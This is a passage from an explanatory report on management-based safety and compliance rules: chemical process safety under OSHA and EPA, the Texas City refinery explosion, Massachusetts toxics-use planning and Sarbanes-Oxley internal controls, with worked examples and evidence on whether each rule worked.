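The two rules overlap so much that a plant can use one management system for both. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the RMP rule, describes the prevention duties in the rule's strictest tier as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's. EPA also requires a plant to model its worst-case release, report its recent accidents, coordinate with local emergency services and send the agency a summary of its plan. About 11,500 facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and food manufacturers, hold enough of a listed chemical to fall under the RMP rule.

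### What a plant must do

PSM centres on the process hazard analysis. A team, including at least one employee with experience of the process, identifies what could go wrong, what safeguards exist and what would happen if they failed. The firm studies its most dangerous processes first, ranking them by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any previous incidents. It must resolve the team's recommendations and update the analysis at least every five years.

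The plant must also write operating procedures for normal running, startup and emergencies, and certify every year that they are current. Under a duty called management of change, it must assess the effect on safety before it changes a chemical, a piece of equipment or a procedure. A hazard analysis describes the plant as it was when the team met, and a new pump or a higher temperature can make the analysis wrong.

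The firm must start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. This includes near misses, which are far more common than disasters. The firm must also audit its own compliance every three years, and may use its own staff. Other duties cover training, contractors and maintaining critical equipment. OSHA does not approve any of this work in advance.

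### A hazard analysis for a storage tank

Consider a tank of flammable solvent that a worker fills through a pipe while watching a level gauge. Many teams would use a hazard and operability study, which combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as level, flow and pressure. Part of the result might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
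|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More level** | Gauge sticks and the worker keeps filling | Solvent overflows and its vapour ignites | High-level alarm | Add a valve that stops filling automatically |
| **Reverse flow** | Pump stops during filling | Solvent runs back towards the delivery lorry | One-way valve | Test the valve every year |
| **Less pressure** | Worker empties the tank while its vent is blocked | Tank buckles inwards and leaks | Vent | Check the vent before each transfer |

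The team can also estimate how often an accident would happen. Suppose that the gauge sticks during filling once every ten years and that the alarm fails one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an overflow in any year is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about once a century

An automatic valve that fails one time in a hundred would reduce overflows from about once a century to about once in 10,000 years. These illustrative figures assume that the gauge and the alarm use separate sensors and that somebody tests both. If the alarm broke two years ago and nobody noticed, a tank without the valve will overflow about once every ten years, while the analysis on file still lists the rate as once a century.

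### What accident data can show

Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the two rules improved safety practices, and industry and unions have supported them. It is harder to show that the rules reduced accidents.

EPA counted 147 reportable accidents at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023. The rate fell from about 1.2 accidents per 100 facilities to 0.7. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since a yearly count of around 100 independent accidents would normally vary by only about ten. But the RMP rule already applied to these facilities in 2014, so the decline can't show what would have happened without it. Newer equipment or the closure of old plants could also have reduced accidents.

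By contrast, SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that industrial releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both figures could be right if they cover different sites, periods or kinds of accident.

Paul Kleindorfer and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied the accident histories that plants file with EPA and found more accidents at plants with larger inventories of hazardous chemicals. Because the strictest RMP tier contains the more dangerous processes, comparing its plants with those in the lightest tier could misleadingly suggest that strict regulation causes accidents.

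The chemical industry's damage claims fell 40% between 1987 and 1997. Coglianese and Lazer cite this figure but warn that it does not control for other causes. The dates also weaken the case for crediting the rules with the fall, since OSHA issued PSM about halfway through the period and plants did not have to comply with RMP until 1999. The US chemical industry had also started a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1988. A few very large accidents can dominate a year's claims, so the size of the fall depends partly on which years one compares.

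A comparison like the one Minor and Parrett made for juice would need claims data from similar plants not covered by the rules. If claims at those plants fell by 30%, the rules might account for about 10 of the 40 percentage points, but if they also fell by 40%, the rules might have made no difference. Plants that hold slightly less of a chemical than the RMP threshold would be a natural comparison group, but they don't have to file accident histories with EPA.

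The managers of a single plant can learn even less from accident counts, because at the 2023 rate an average facility would have one reportable accident about every 140 years.

### The explosion at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was the third largest in the United States, and both PSM and RMP applied to it. On 23 March 2005 its workers were restarting a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The startup procedure required them to send liquid from the tower to storage, but an operator had closed the outlet valve. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off.

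Liquid then spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency releases, which had a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled and liquid shot out of the stack. It evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. It injured another 180 people and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses.

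The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, an independent federal agency, published its final report on the accident in March 2007. It found failures in most of the activities that PSM is meant to govern:

| Activity | What CSB found at Texas City |
|---|---|
| **Safety studies** | Nobody had completed a safety study of the relief valve system |
| **Operating procedures** | The procedures were outdated, and operators believed they could alter or ignore them |
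| **Training** | The central training staff had shrunk from 28 to eight |
| **Maintenance** | The startup went ahead despite reported faults in the level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure control valve |
| **Incident investigation** | Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated eight earlier serious releases from the stack |
| **Audits** | Audits and surveys found deep-seated problems, but managers typically did "too little, too late" |

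Some of this was paper compliance. CSB described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off safety requirements they had not met. But BP also failed to act on hazards its own people had identified. In 2002 its engineers proposed connecting the blowdown system to a flare, which would have burned escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP targeted budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, even though much of the refinery was in disrepair.

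OSHA put little pressure on the company before the explosion. In 1992 the agency cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. OSHA inspected the refinery several times before 2005, mostly in response to deaths, and did not recognise the risk of a catastrophe. Few of its inspectors had the training for a full process safety inspection. After the explosion it found 301 egregious wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history.

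That fine was about 1.4% of the financial losses from the accident. BP therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent the explosion whatever OSHA did, if its managers recognised how likely one was. Coglianese and Lazer assume in their simple model that a firm knows this likelihood, but at Texas City the company's main measure of safety made an explosion look less likely than it was.

### Injury rates and process safety indicators

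Texas City had a very low personal injury rate, and BP relied on it as a sign that the refinery was safe. The standard measure is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Better gloves and handrails might halve this rate within a year without fixing a broken level gauge or an undersized drum. OSHA's version of the rate leaves out deaths, while BP's version included them but counted a death the same as an injury.

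The injury rate appealed to managers because injuries happen often enough to show trends and allow comparisons between sites. BP's safety campaigns, goals and rewards focused on workers' personal safety. OSHA had a similar blind spot because it targeted its inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Both cases fit what the National Academies call the streetlight effect.

Other evidence suggested that the refinery was more dangerous than its injury rate implied. Accidents there had killed 23 people in the 30 years before the explosion, and the CSB records "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005.

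On the CSB's recommendation, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The panel did not try to determine the causes of the explosion. In January 2007 it reported significant process safety problems at all five sites, including Texas City, along with tolerance of "serious deviations from safe operating practices".

The CSB called on the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's US trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop better safety indicators. In 2010 the institute published a standard with four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious leaks and Tier 2 counts smaller ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, such as a relief valve opening or a process exceeding its safe limits. Tier 4 tracks safety work, including overdue inspections, unfinished repairs and incomplete training. Tiers 3 and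 4 serve mainly as leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

These measures would have given BP's managers very different information: the stack had released flammable material eight times, the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups of the unit, and the level indicator needed repair.

Firms can manipulate the new indicators too. Managers can close a repair order without a proper repair, or discourage workers from reporting near misses. CSB found that some Texas City workers feared retaliation for raising safety problems, so few near-miss reports there might only have reflected that fear. The standard has not ended fatal refinery accidents either. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

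### The dispute over safer alternatives

PSM and the original RMP rule require a plant to control the hazards of its process, but not to consider whether a less dangerous process could replace it. EPA has changed its position several times on whether to require this. In a safer technology and alternatives analysis, the owner of the solvent tank would consider storing less solvent or switching to one that does not burn, changes that engineers call inherently safer design. The owner would also consider passive measures such as a wall around the tank, active ones such as an automatic valve, and procedural ones such as a limit on how full the tank may be.

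President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The review led to the first of four proposals and rules that have reversed one another. They deal in part with third-party audits. PSM requires an audit every three years, but a third party does not have to carry it out.

| | Safer alternatives | Third-party audits |
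|---|---|---|
| **2017 rule** | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants must analyse them | Required after a reportable accident |
| **2019 rule** | Requirement removed | Requirement removed |
| **2024 rule** | Petroleum and chemical plants must analyse them, and some must adopt at least one measure | Required after a reportable accident |
| **2026 proposal** | Only new processes need an analysis | Either no requirement, or required after two accidents in five years |

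The 2024 rule requires some plants to adopt at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of other measures that protects people equally well. This requirement applies to petroleum and chemical plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride, and plants that have had an accident since their last hazard analysis.

EPA argues in its 2026 proposal that accidents were already falling before the 2024 changes, so many plants must already have had good prevention programmes. It says it has no specific data showing that the new requirements would prevent accidents, and would rather use enforcement against individual plants that perform badly. Industry groups raised similar objections about cost and lack of evidence when they asked EPA to reconsider the 2017 rule. EPA estimates that its proposal would save $235 million to $240 million a year,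 including about $169 million from no longer requiring plants to implement safer alternatives. Dropping third-party audits would save at most $7.5 million a year, so cost is a much weaker argument against the audits.

Advocates of stricter rules point to the harm that still occurs. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, counts more than 2,800 reported incidents at RMP facilities since 2004 in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. They killed 113 people, left about 20,000 others injured or seeking medical care, and did $6.74 billion in property damage. The property damage averages roughly $300 million a year, and the 2024 requirements would have to prevent about three-quarters of it to cover their cost on that basis alone. But that calculation leaves out deaths, injuries, evacuations and lost production, as well as the chance of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal,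 which two decades of US data are unlikely to contain.

The direct evidence on safer alternatives is thin. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates were no lower in states and localities with similar requirements than nationally. By 2022 it had concluded that the data from New Jersey, which has such a programme, was inconclusive because plants in the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. If New Jersey could expect ten accidents in a decade without a programme, it would have about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer even if its programme had no effect. A programme that halved accidents could therefore easily go undetected. EPA's lack of data leaves the benefits uncertain, but it is poor evidence that there are none.

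*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane, said that a final rule was expected later that year. Plants must comply with the 2024 rule's safer-alternatives and audit requirements by 10 May 2027 unless EPA changes the rule first.

### An investigator separate from the regulator

Congress established CSB in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, and the board began work in 1998. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules or issue fines. The Trump administration wants to close the board and argues that it duplicates the capabilities of EPA and OSHA, according to Control's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025).

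The Texas City investigation is good evidence against that argument. OSHA was looking for violations by BP and had little reason to publicise its own withdrawn citation or its shortage of trained inspectors. The CSB examined OSHA as well as BP. It also traced the explosion to executives' budget decisions and weak oversight by BP's board, which a list of violations at one refinery might never have included.

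Investigations can also reveal what a company knew beforehand. In May 2026 a chemical tank at a paper mill in Washington state failed and killed 11 people. Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before the failure. The inspection had identified the danger in time for the mill to act, though it is unclear whether PSM or RMP covered the tank.

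CSB depends on companies and regulators to take its advice. The news site TribLive reports that companies tend to follow it, but some do not. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) describes the board's unanswered letters to Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, had a fatal explosion in 2021. CSB sent one of the letters after the company pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the accident.

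The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has just over 40 employees. Congress refused repeated White House requests to eliminate its funding and gave it $14 million to operate until 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* records another proposal to end the funding. The board was still publishing major investigations in September 2026, when it reported on a furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) puts the property damage from that accident at $95 million, nearly seven times the board's annual budget.

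## Toxic chemical use: laws that require a plan but no action

The federal accident rules apply nationwide, so researchers have few similar plants outside the rules for comparison. State laws on the everyday use of toxic chemicals allow a much better comparison. During the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws that required manufacturers to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Large manufacturing plants in every state, with or without such a law, had to report their releases to the same federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The Massachusetts planning law, one of the best known, lets a firm write a plan and then ignore it.

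### The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) to public concern about a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn. The cases emerged in the early 1980s, and many residents blamed toxic contamination. By the late 1980s a campaign group, the Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed the resulting compromise, TURA, in 1989.

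TURA applies to facilities that use large amounts of toxic chemicals. Each facility must analyse how the chemicals move through its operations, report to the state how much it uses and releases, and look for ways to use less. State regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate the options, and a planner authorised by the state must certify that the plan meets the criteria. According to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's page *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, facilities repeat the planning every two years and pay an annual fee. The fees fund training, grants and technical assistance to help firms plan.

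The firm does not have to carry out the plan, publish it or meet any target for reducing its chemical use.

### The state's own figures

Massachusetts reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and that toxic releases fell by 87%. The state claimed that TURA was at least partly responsible. Coglianese and Lazer also cite a 1997 survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects identified through planning. That figure is high for a law that doesn't require action, but it would include a facility that completed one cheap project and dropped nine expensive ones. Some facilities might have done the same projects without the law.

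Reported releases also fell nationally, by more than 45% in the two decades after the TRI began in 1986. Massachusetts did better than the national average during the 1990s, but so did many other New England states, including some with no comparable planning law. Something else the region had in common, such as the decline of older factories, might therefore explain part of the improvement.

The state's later figures suggest that progress slowed. TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview* reports that chemical use fell 66% between 1990 and 2016. If that figure is comparable with the earlier one, use fell about 6% a year until 1999 and about 3% a year afterwards. Firms may have made the easiest reductions first, which would fit the National Academies' warning about planning rules losing their effect. But these are statewide totals, and changes in the economy could also explain the slowdown.

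### Bennear's comparison of 31,000 plants

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used differences between states to separate the effect of planning laws from the national trend. Like Minor and Parrett in their study of juice, she compared plants with and without a duty to plan. Her data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

To illustrate the method with made-up figures, suppose that a typical plant in a state with a planning law cut its releases from 200,000 pounds a year to 110,000, while a similar plant in a state without one went from 200,000 to 170,000. Releases fell by 90,000 pounds at the first plant and 30,000 at the second, so the method attributes the difference of 60,000 pounds to the law.

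Bennear found that plants subject to planning laws reduced their releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to carry out source reduction, which means preventing waste instead of treating it afterwards. Stavins and Miller give the difference in releases as 30% in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the research project that included her study. Coglianese and Nash report it as nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

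The analysis controlled for differences between plants and their parent firms, other regulations, and the environmental preferences of each state's residents. Residents' preferences matter because states did not adopt planning laws at random. In Massachusetts the law grew out of a public campaign against toxic chemicals, and the same campaign could have led firms to cut pollution even if the law had failed. The controls reduce this problem, but they can't capture every reason some states passed a law and others didn't.

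It is also hard to attribute the whole effect to planning. The fourteen states required firms to file public progress reports along with their plans, and four states made firms disclose their annual use of toxic chemicals. Stavins and Miller point out that progress reports make it easier to compare plants in the same industry, which could put pressure on plants that lag behind. Some planning laws also require more than the one in Massachusetts. The Arizona Department of Environmental Quality, for example, tells firms above certain thresholds that they must "prepare and implement" a plan. An average across states can therefore mix the effect of planning with the effects of publicity and of a duty to carry out the plan.

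Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect than Bennear. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced releases by 11 to 15%. They studied a wider set of programmes (technical assistance, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report), so their estimate does not directly test Bennear's.

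Bui and Kapon found that plants reduced their releases more when other plants in their industry had access to advice programmes, even if those plants were in other states. If planning laws spread knowledge in the same way, some plants in Bennear's comparison group also benefited from them, and she would have underestimated the laws' effect. The same spread of knowledge could also explain a little of the improvement in the rest of New England, but probably not much, since Bui and Kapon found that information spread mainly within industries and less between neighbouring states.

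### Reporting thresholds and unverified releases

All these estimates rely on firms' own reports. A plant has to report a chemical to the TRI only if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount. If its use drops just below the threshold, its releases of that chemical disappear from the data, although the actual releases may hardly change.

Stavins and Miller illustrate the problem with a plant that reports releasing 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has fallen below the threshold. The plant's total for 1993 depends on what one assumes about the missing chemical:

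| Assumption about the second chemical | Total releases in 1993 | Fall since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped | 495 pounds | 50.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all plants | 970 pounds | 3% |
| Releases did not change | 995 pounds | 0.5% |

Government agencies and researchers usually make the first assumption without saying so. The project's researchers could test it in Massachusetts because the state collects data on chemical use and invites firms to explain why they stopped reporting a chemical. About a third of the firms that stopped gave an explanation. The researchers used those answers to predict the other firms' reasons, and concluded that up to 40% of the apparent decline in the state's TRI releases might be due to the reporting threshold.

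That is an upper bound because it assumes that a plant keeps releasing a chemical at the last reported level forever. If the same bound applied to the state's 87% figure, the true decline would be about 52%, which is still a large improvement.

The reporting threshold would distort Bennear's comparison if plants in states with planning laws dropped below it more often than plants elsewhere. They have an extra reason to do so where the planning duty has a similar threshold, as in Massachusetts, because a plant can escape some of its planning work by using slightly less of a chemical. This could make planning laws look more effective than they are. Bui and Kapon included only plants that had to report every year, which may be one reason their estimate is lower.

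Firms might also report inaccurately. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier version of this research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. A firm that has been understating its releases may report more once it expects an inspector to check.

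Even accurate totals in pounds are a poor measure of danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. Bennear's study is still the best evidence that a planning law can change what firms do, because it compares regulated plants with unregulated ones over the same years. We can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, and least confident that it benefited people's health.

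### Why firms acted on plans they could ignore

Toxic waste is often material that a firm bought and then lost. Suppose a factory spends $80,000 a year on solvent for cleaning metal parts, and a quarter of it evaporates from open tanks. Lids that cost $15,000 and halve the loss would save $10,000 a year and pay for themselves in 18 months. Once a planner points this out, the factory doesn't need a regulator to make it buy the lids.

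Switching to a water-based cleaner might eliminate the solvent. But if the new equipment cost $400,000 and saved $20,000 a year, the factory would need 20 years to recover the money. TURA allows the factory to record this option in its plan and do nothing about it, even if the switch would protect workers and neighbours far more than the lids would.

Massachusetts designed the law around the first kind of measure. Its environmental agency told firms that planning would help them find reductions that "make economic sense for them". This is Scenario B in Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms miss profitable measures because they do not think looking for them is worth the cost.

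Firms' accounts broadly fit this explanation. In *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, a survey of facilities covered by TURA, the most commonly reported benefits were greater management attention to environmental practices, better worker health and safety, and financial savings. The most common obstacles were technical problems, cost, concerns about product quality and customers' requirements. The answers also fit the view that managers overlook things until a rule draws their attention to them. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using evidence from Massachusetts, because both predict that firms will find and adopt overlooked measures that save money.

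Firms may have written more honest plans because they had no duty to act on them. A Massachusetts firm can list an expensive reduction without committing to pay for it, so it has less reason to avoid bad news than the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's $2 million example.

The same freedom limits what the law can achieve. In *Low Hanging Fruit*, Campbell and Levenstein interviewed certified planners and concluded that planning had brought only limited change. Stavins and Miller are more favourable, noting that plants with low costs will tend to make reductions while plants with high costs will not, so society gets its reductions fairly cheaply. Both views can be correct, because a law that leaves the choice to firms will tend to produce inexpensive reductions and leave the expensive ones undone, however much harm they would prevent.

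Savings have not made the law politically secure. *The experiences of four corporate officials managing compliance* (Reibstein 2011) describes budget cuts and repeated attempts to repeal the law. Every firm must pay the fee and do the planning, but its savings depend on what it finds.

### Risks that bring no saving

Many safety measures resemble the $400,000 cleaner more than the lids. An emergency flare at a refinery costs money to build and maintain, and in most years it saves none. BP's engineers had already proposed one at Texas City, but a law requiring only a plan would not have made the company build it.

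Research on voluntary environmental management systems offers similar evidence. These systems involve much of the same work as a planning law, including setting goals, training staff and checking progress. Coglianese and Nash (2006) cite a study of British facilities which found that those with such systems kept better records and trained workers better than similar facilities without them, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. Coglianese and Nash also review studies that found lower pollution at firms with these systems, and they judge the evidence as a whole to be increasingly positive.

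Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 US manufacturing facilities, including some that had adopted a management system because a customer demanded it. Managers at those facilities reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at facilities without a system. Firms can often save money in these areas. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures of environmental performance. The results rely on managers' own reports, but they are consistent with firms acting mostly where it saves them money.

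Many participants at the workshop where Andrews presented these results held a similar view, according to Coglianese and Nash's account. They thought that the largest environmental improvements require major investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would persuade firms to make such changes. They suggested that government would need to require specific technologies or set strict performance standards.

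A duty to plan can still be useful when nobody yet knows how serious a risk is. In *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, Nash considers TURA as a model for regulating nanomaterials, new materials whose effects on health and the environment are uncertain. She argues that when regulators lack definitive evidence of risk, it is worth considering an approach that generates information and directs managers' attention to hazards. Stavins and Miller similarly suggest planning rules as a fairly cheap way to get some improvement while government learns whether a costly standard would be justified.

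For that to work, the government has to learn something from the plans. The most useful information about an expensive risk is what it would cost to fix and why the firm decided not to fix it. Under TURA, the firm can keep both in its confidential plan.

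## Financial fraud: internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The Act requires every company with publicly traded shares in the United States to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate and detect error or fraud. A company that finds a serious flaw must tell investors, whereas a Massachusetts factory can keep the results of its planning secret.

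Accounting fraud meets both conditions that favour a planning rule. People who commit it try to hide it, and skilfully falsified accounts look much like accurate ones, so regulators cannot easily measure how much fraud there is. Companies also differ in how fraud could happen, so one list of required checks would not suit them all. A supermarket chain records millions of small sales and has to guard its cash and stock. An aircraft manufacturer may earn most of its revenue from a few contracts that run for years, and its profit depends on estimates of how much work it has finished.

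### What the Act requires

Enron, an energy trader, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using partnerships run by its own finance chief. In October 2001 it acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, was inquiring into the partnerships, and within six weeks it was bankrupt. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecommunications company, admitted recording billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which spread the costs over future years and made its current profits look larger. Senior executives had directed both frauds, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' accounts. Thousands of shareholders and employees suffered from failures of this kind, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), and Congress passed the Act in July 2002.

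Four of its provisions concern controls and certification:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 302** | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify that each report contains no material misstatement, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses |
| **Section 906** | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify that each report fairly presents the company's finances, with criminal penalties for a false certificate |
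| **Section 404(a)** | Management | Assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting are effective, and publish the conclusion |
| **Section 404(b)** | Outside auditor, at larger companies | Test the controls and publish a separate opinion on them |

The Act also created a regulator for auditors, but it did not tell companies which controls to have. A 1977 law already required controls good enough to give "reasonable assurances" of accurate accounts. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), points out that the 2002 Act left this standard unchanged. A company can keep a control that its auditor considers weak, but it must disclose the weakness publicly. The Act relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to make the company fix it. Massachusetts relied instead on savings from reduced waste to persuade firms to act on their plans.

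Executives also face personal penalties, whereas a fine on the company, like the one BP paid after Texas City, falls mainly on shareholders. Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate risks up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. Because these penalties depend on what executives knew, they could encourage executives not to ask questions. Section 302 makes ignorance harder to plead by requiring the same executives to certify that they have evaluated the controls.

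The effect of certification is difficult to estimate because the requirement applied to companies of every size at about the same time, so researchers had no similar group of exempt companies for comparison. Much more is known about the effects of Section 404, which took effect in stages according to company size.

### From a revenue entry to a material weakness

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps has annual revenue of $400 million. A sales manager who is short of the December target might record revenue from an order that will not ship until January, which would put the profit in the wrong year. To guard against this, the company requires someone in finance to check the signed order and the shipping record and approve every revenue entry above $100,000 before it reaches the accounts. The control depends on the approver having no stake in the sales target.

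The company's internal auditors then test the control. They pick 40 of the year's 900 large entries at random and look for the paperwork. Six fail, four because the approval is dated after the entry reached the accounts and two because there is no shipping record.

All six sales may be genuine. The auditors must also consider how large an error the control could have missed. If the 900 entries were worth $200 million in total and the sample is typical, the amount of revenue that nobody checked properly is about:

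$200 million × 6/40 = $30 million

If an error of $5 million would matter to investors, and no later check would be likely to catch it, the company has a material weakness. Management cannot describe the controls as effective if there is even one material weakness, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. The company has to disclose the weakness in its annual report, and most companies would also describe how they plan to fix it. At larger companies, the outside auditor does its own testing of the controls.

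A company can sometimes avoid this result, because management assesses the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year. If it finds the missing approvals in June, it can retrain the approver, test again in the autumn and report nothing. That is usually a good outcome, because the control now works. But Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, note that managers who are committing fraud have a particular reason to fix weaknesses before year end, since a reported weakness would draw attention to the accounts.

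Management can also dispute the severity, for example by arguing that a routine comparison of December revenue with December shipments would have caught any large error. The auditors would have to judge whether that is true, much as a meat inspector has to judge whether a plant was right to rate *Listeria* as unlikely.

### Effects on the accounts

When Section 404 took effect in late 2004, US companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million could delay complying. Companies just below and just above that threshold are probably similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference between them is likely to come from the rule. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this comparison and found that companies subject to the section reported their earnings more conservatively. Compliance also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced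 the market value of small firms.

Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, quotes figures from an early draft of the study, which may differ from the published ones. Average annual audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300. For a company with a $75 million float, the extra $511,600 each year is about 0.7% of the value of its public shares. Discretionary accruals fell by $8.8 million. These are the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement rather than on cash received or paid, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Managers who want to make the accounts look better often do so by adjusting these accruals.

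The design is strong, but the results cover only small companies during the first and most expensive years. Some companies may also have deliberately kept their float below $75 million, which would make the two groups less alike.

Management's own assessment seems to have some effect even without an auditor's opinion. The smallest companies later had to comply with Section 404(a) but not 404(b). *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared them with slightly larger companies already subject to Section 404. Discretionary accruals and the likelihood of a material misstatement both fell significantly more at the smallest companies. These companies may have had more room to improve because they started later.

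Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting appears to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act as a whole caused the improvement is weak. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules at about the same time, and the scandals gave boards and auditors reason to be more careful.

More cautious accounts do not necessarily mean less fraud. A company that hires a competent accountant will make fewer honest mistakes, and its discretionary accruals may fall even if nobody meant to deceive investors. Donelson and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributed the poorer accounts of companies with weak controls to errors rather than deliberate manipulation.

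### Weaknesses that companies reported too late

Disclosure can warn investors only if it comes before the accounts go wrong. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that later restated their accounts, meaning that they corrected published figures, and that could be shown to have had weak controls at the time of the original error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness to investors that year. The rest, along with their auditors, had described the controls as effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

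A larger sample gives a similar result. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to an American Accounting Association press release, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged in hindsight that their controls had been weak. So about 30% of the companies that acknowledged a weakness (134 of 448) had reported it beforehand.

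Both samples leave out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate their accounts. Disclosure worked best at those companies, so the 30% figure probably understates how often it works. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their findings may not apply to companies that did not restate. The findings are still a serious problem for a law that depends on disclosure, because investors in restating companies most needed a warning.

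Some companies may simply have missed their weaknesses, but incentives also seem to have affected reporting. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside capital or paid their auditor larger fees for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or management. A new finance chief can report a weakness and blame it on a predecessor.

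Penalties for staying silent do not appear to outweigh these incentives. Rice and colleagues conclude that neither private lawsuits nor SEC sanctions are likely to give companies a strong reason to comply. They argue that a company that has reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that its managers were unaware of it, so an honest report can be used against those managers after a restatement. This can give a company a reason not to record a weakness, whereas the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's numerical example avoids looking for a hazard because it would have to pay to fix it.

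### Controls and fraud by senior managers

Internal controls work best against mistakes and fraud by junior staff. At the pump company, the approver can stop a sales manager from recording January's orders in December. But if the finance chief asks for the same thing, the approver may sign to keep the job. Accountants call this management override, and it happened at Enron and WorldCom. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main US body, warned in 2005 that companies could not rely on otherwise effective controls to stop fraud by senior management.

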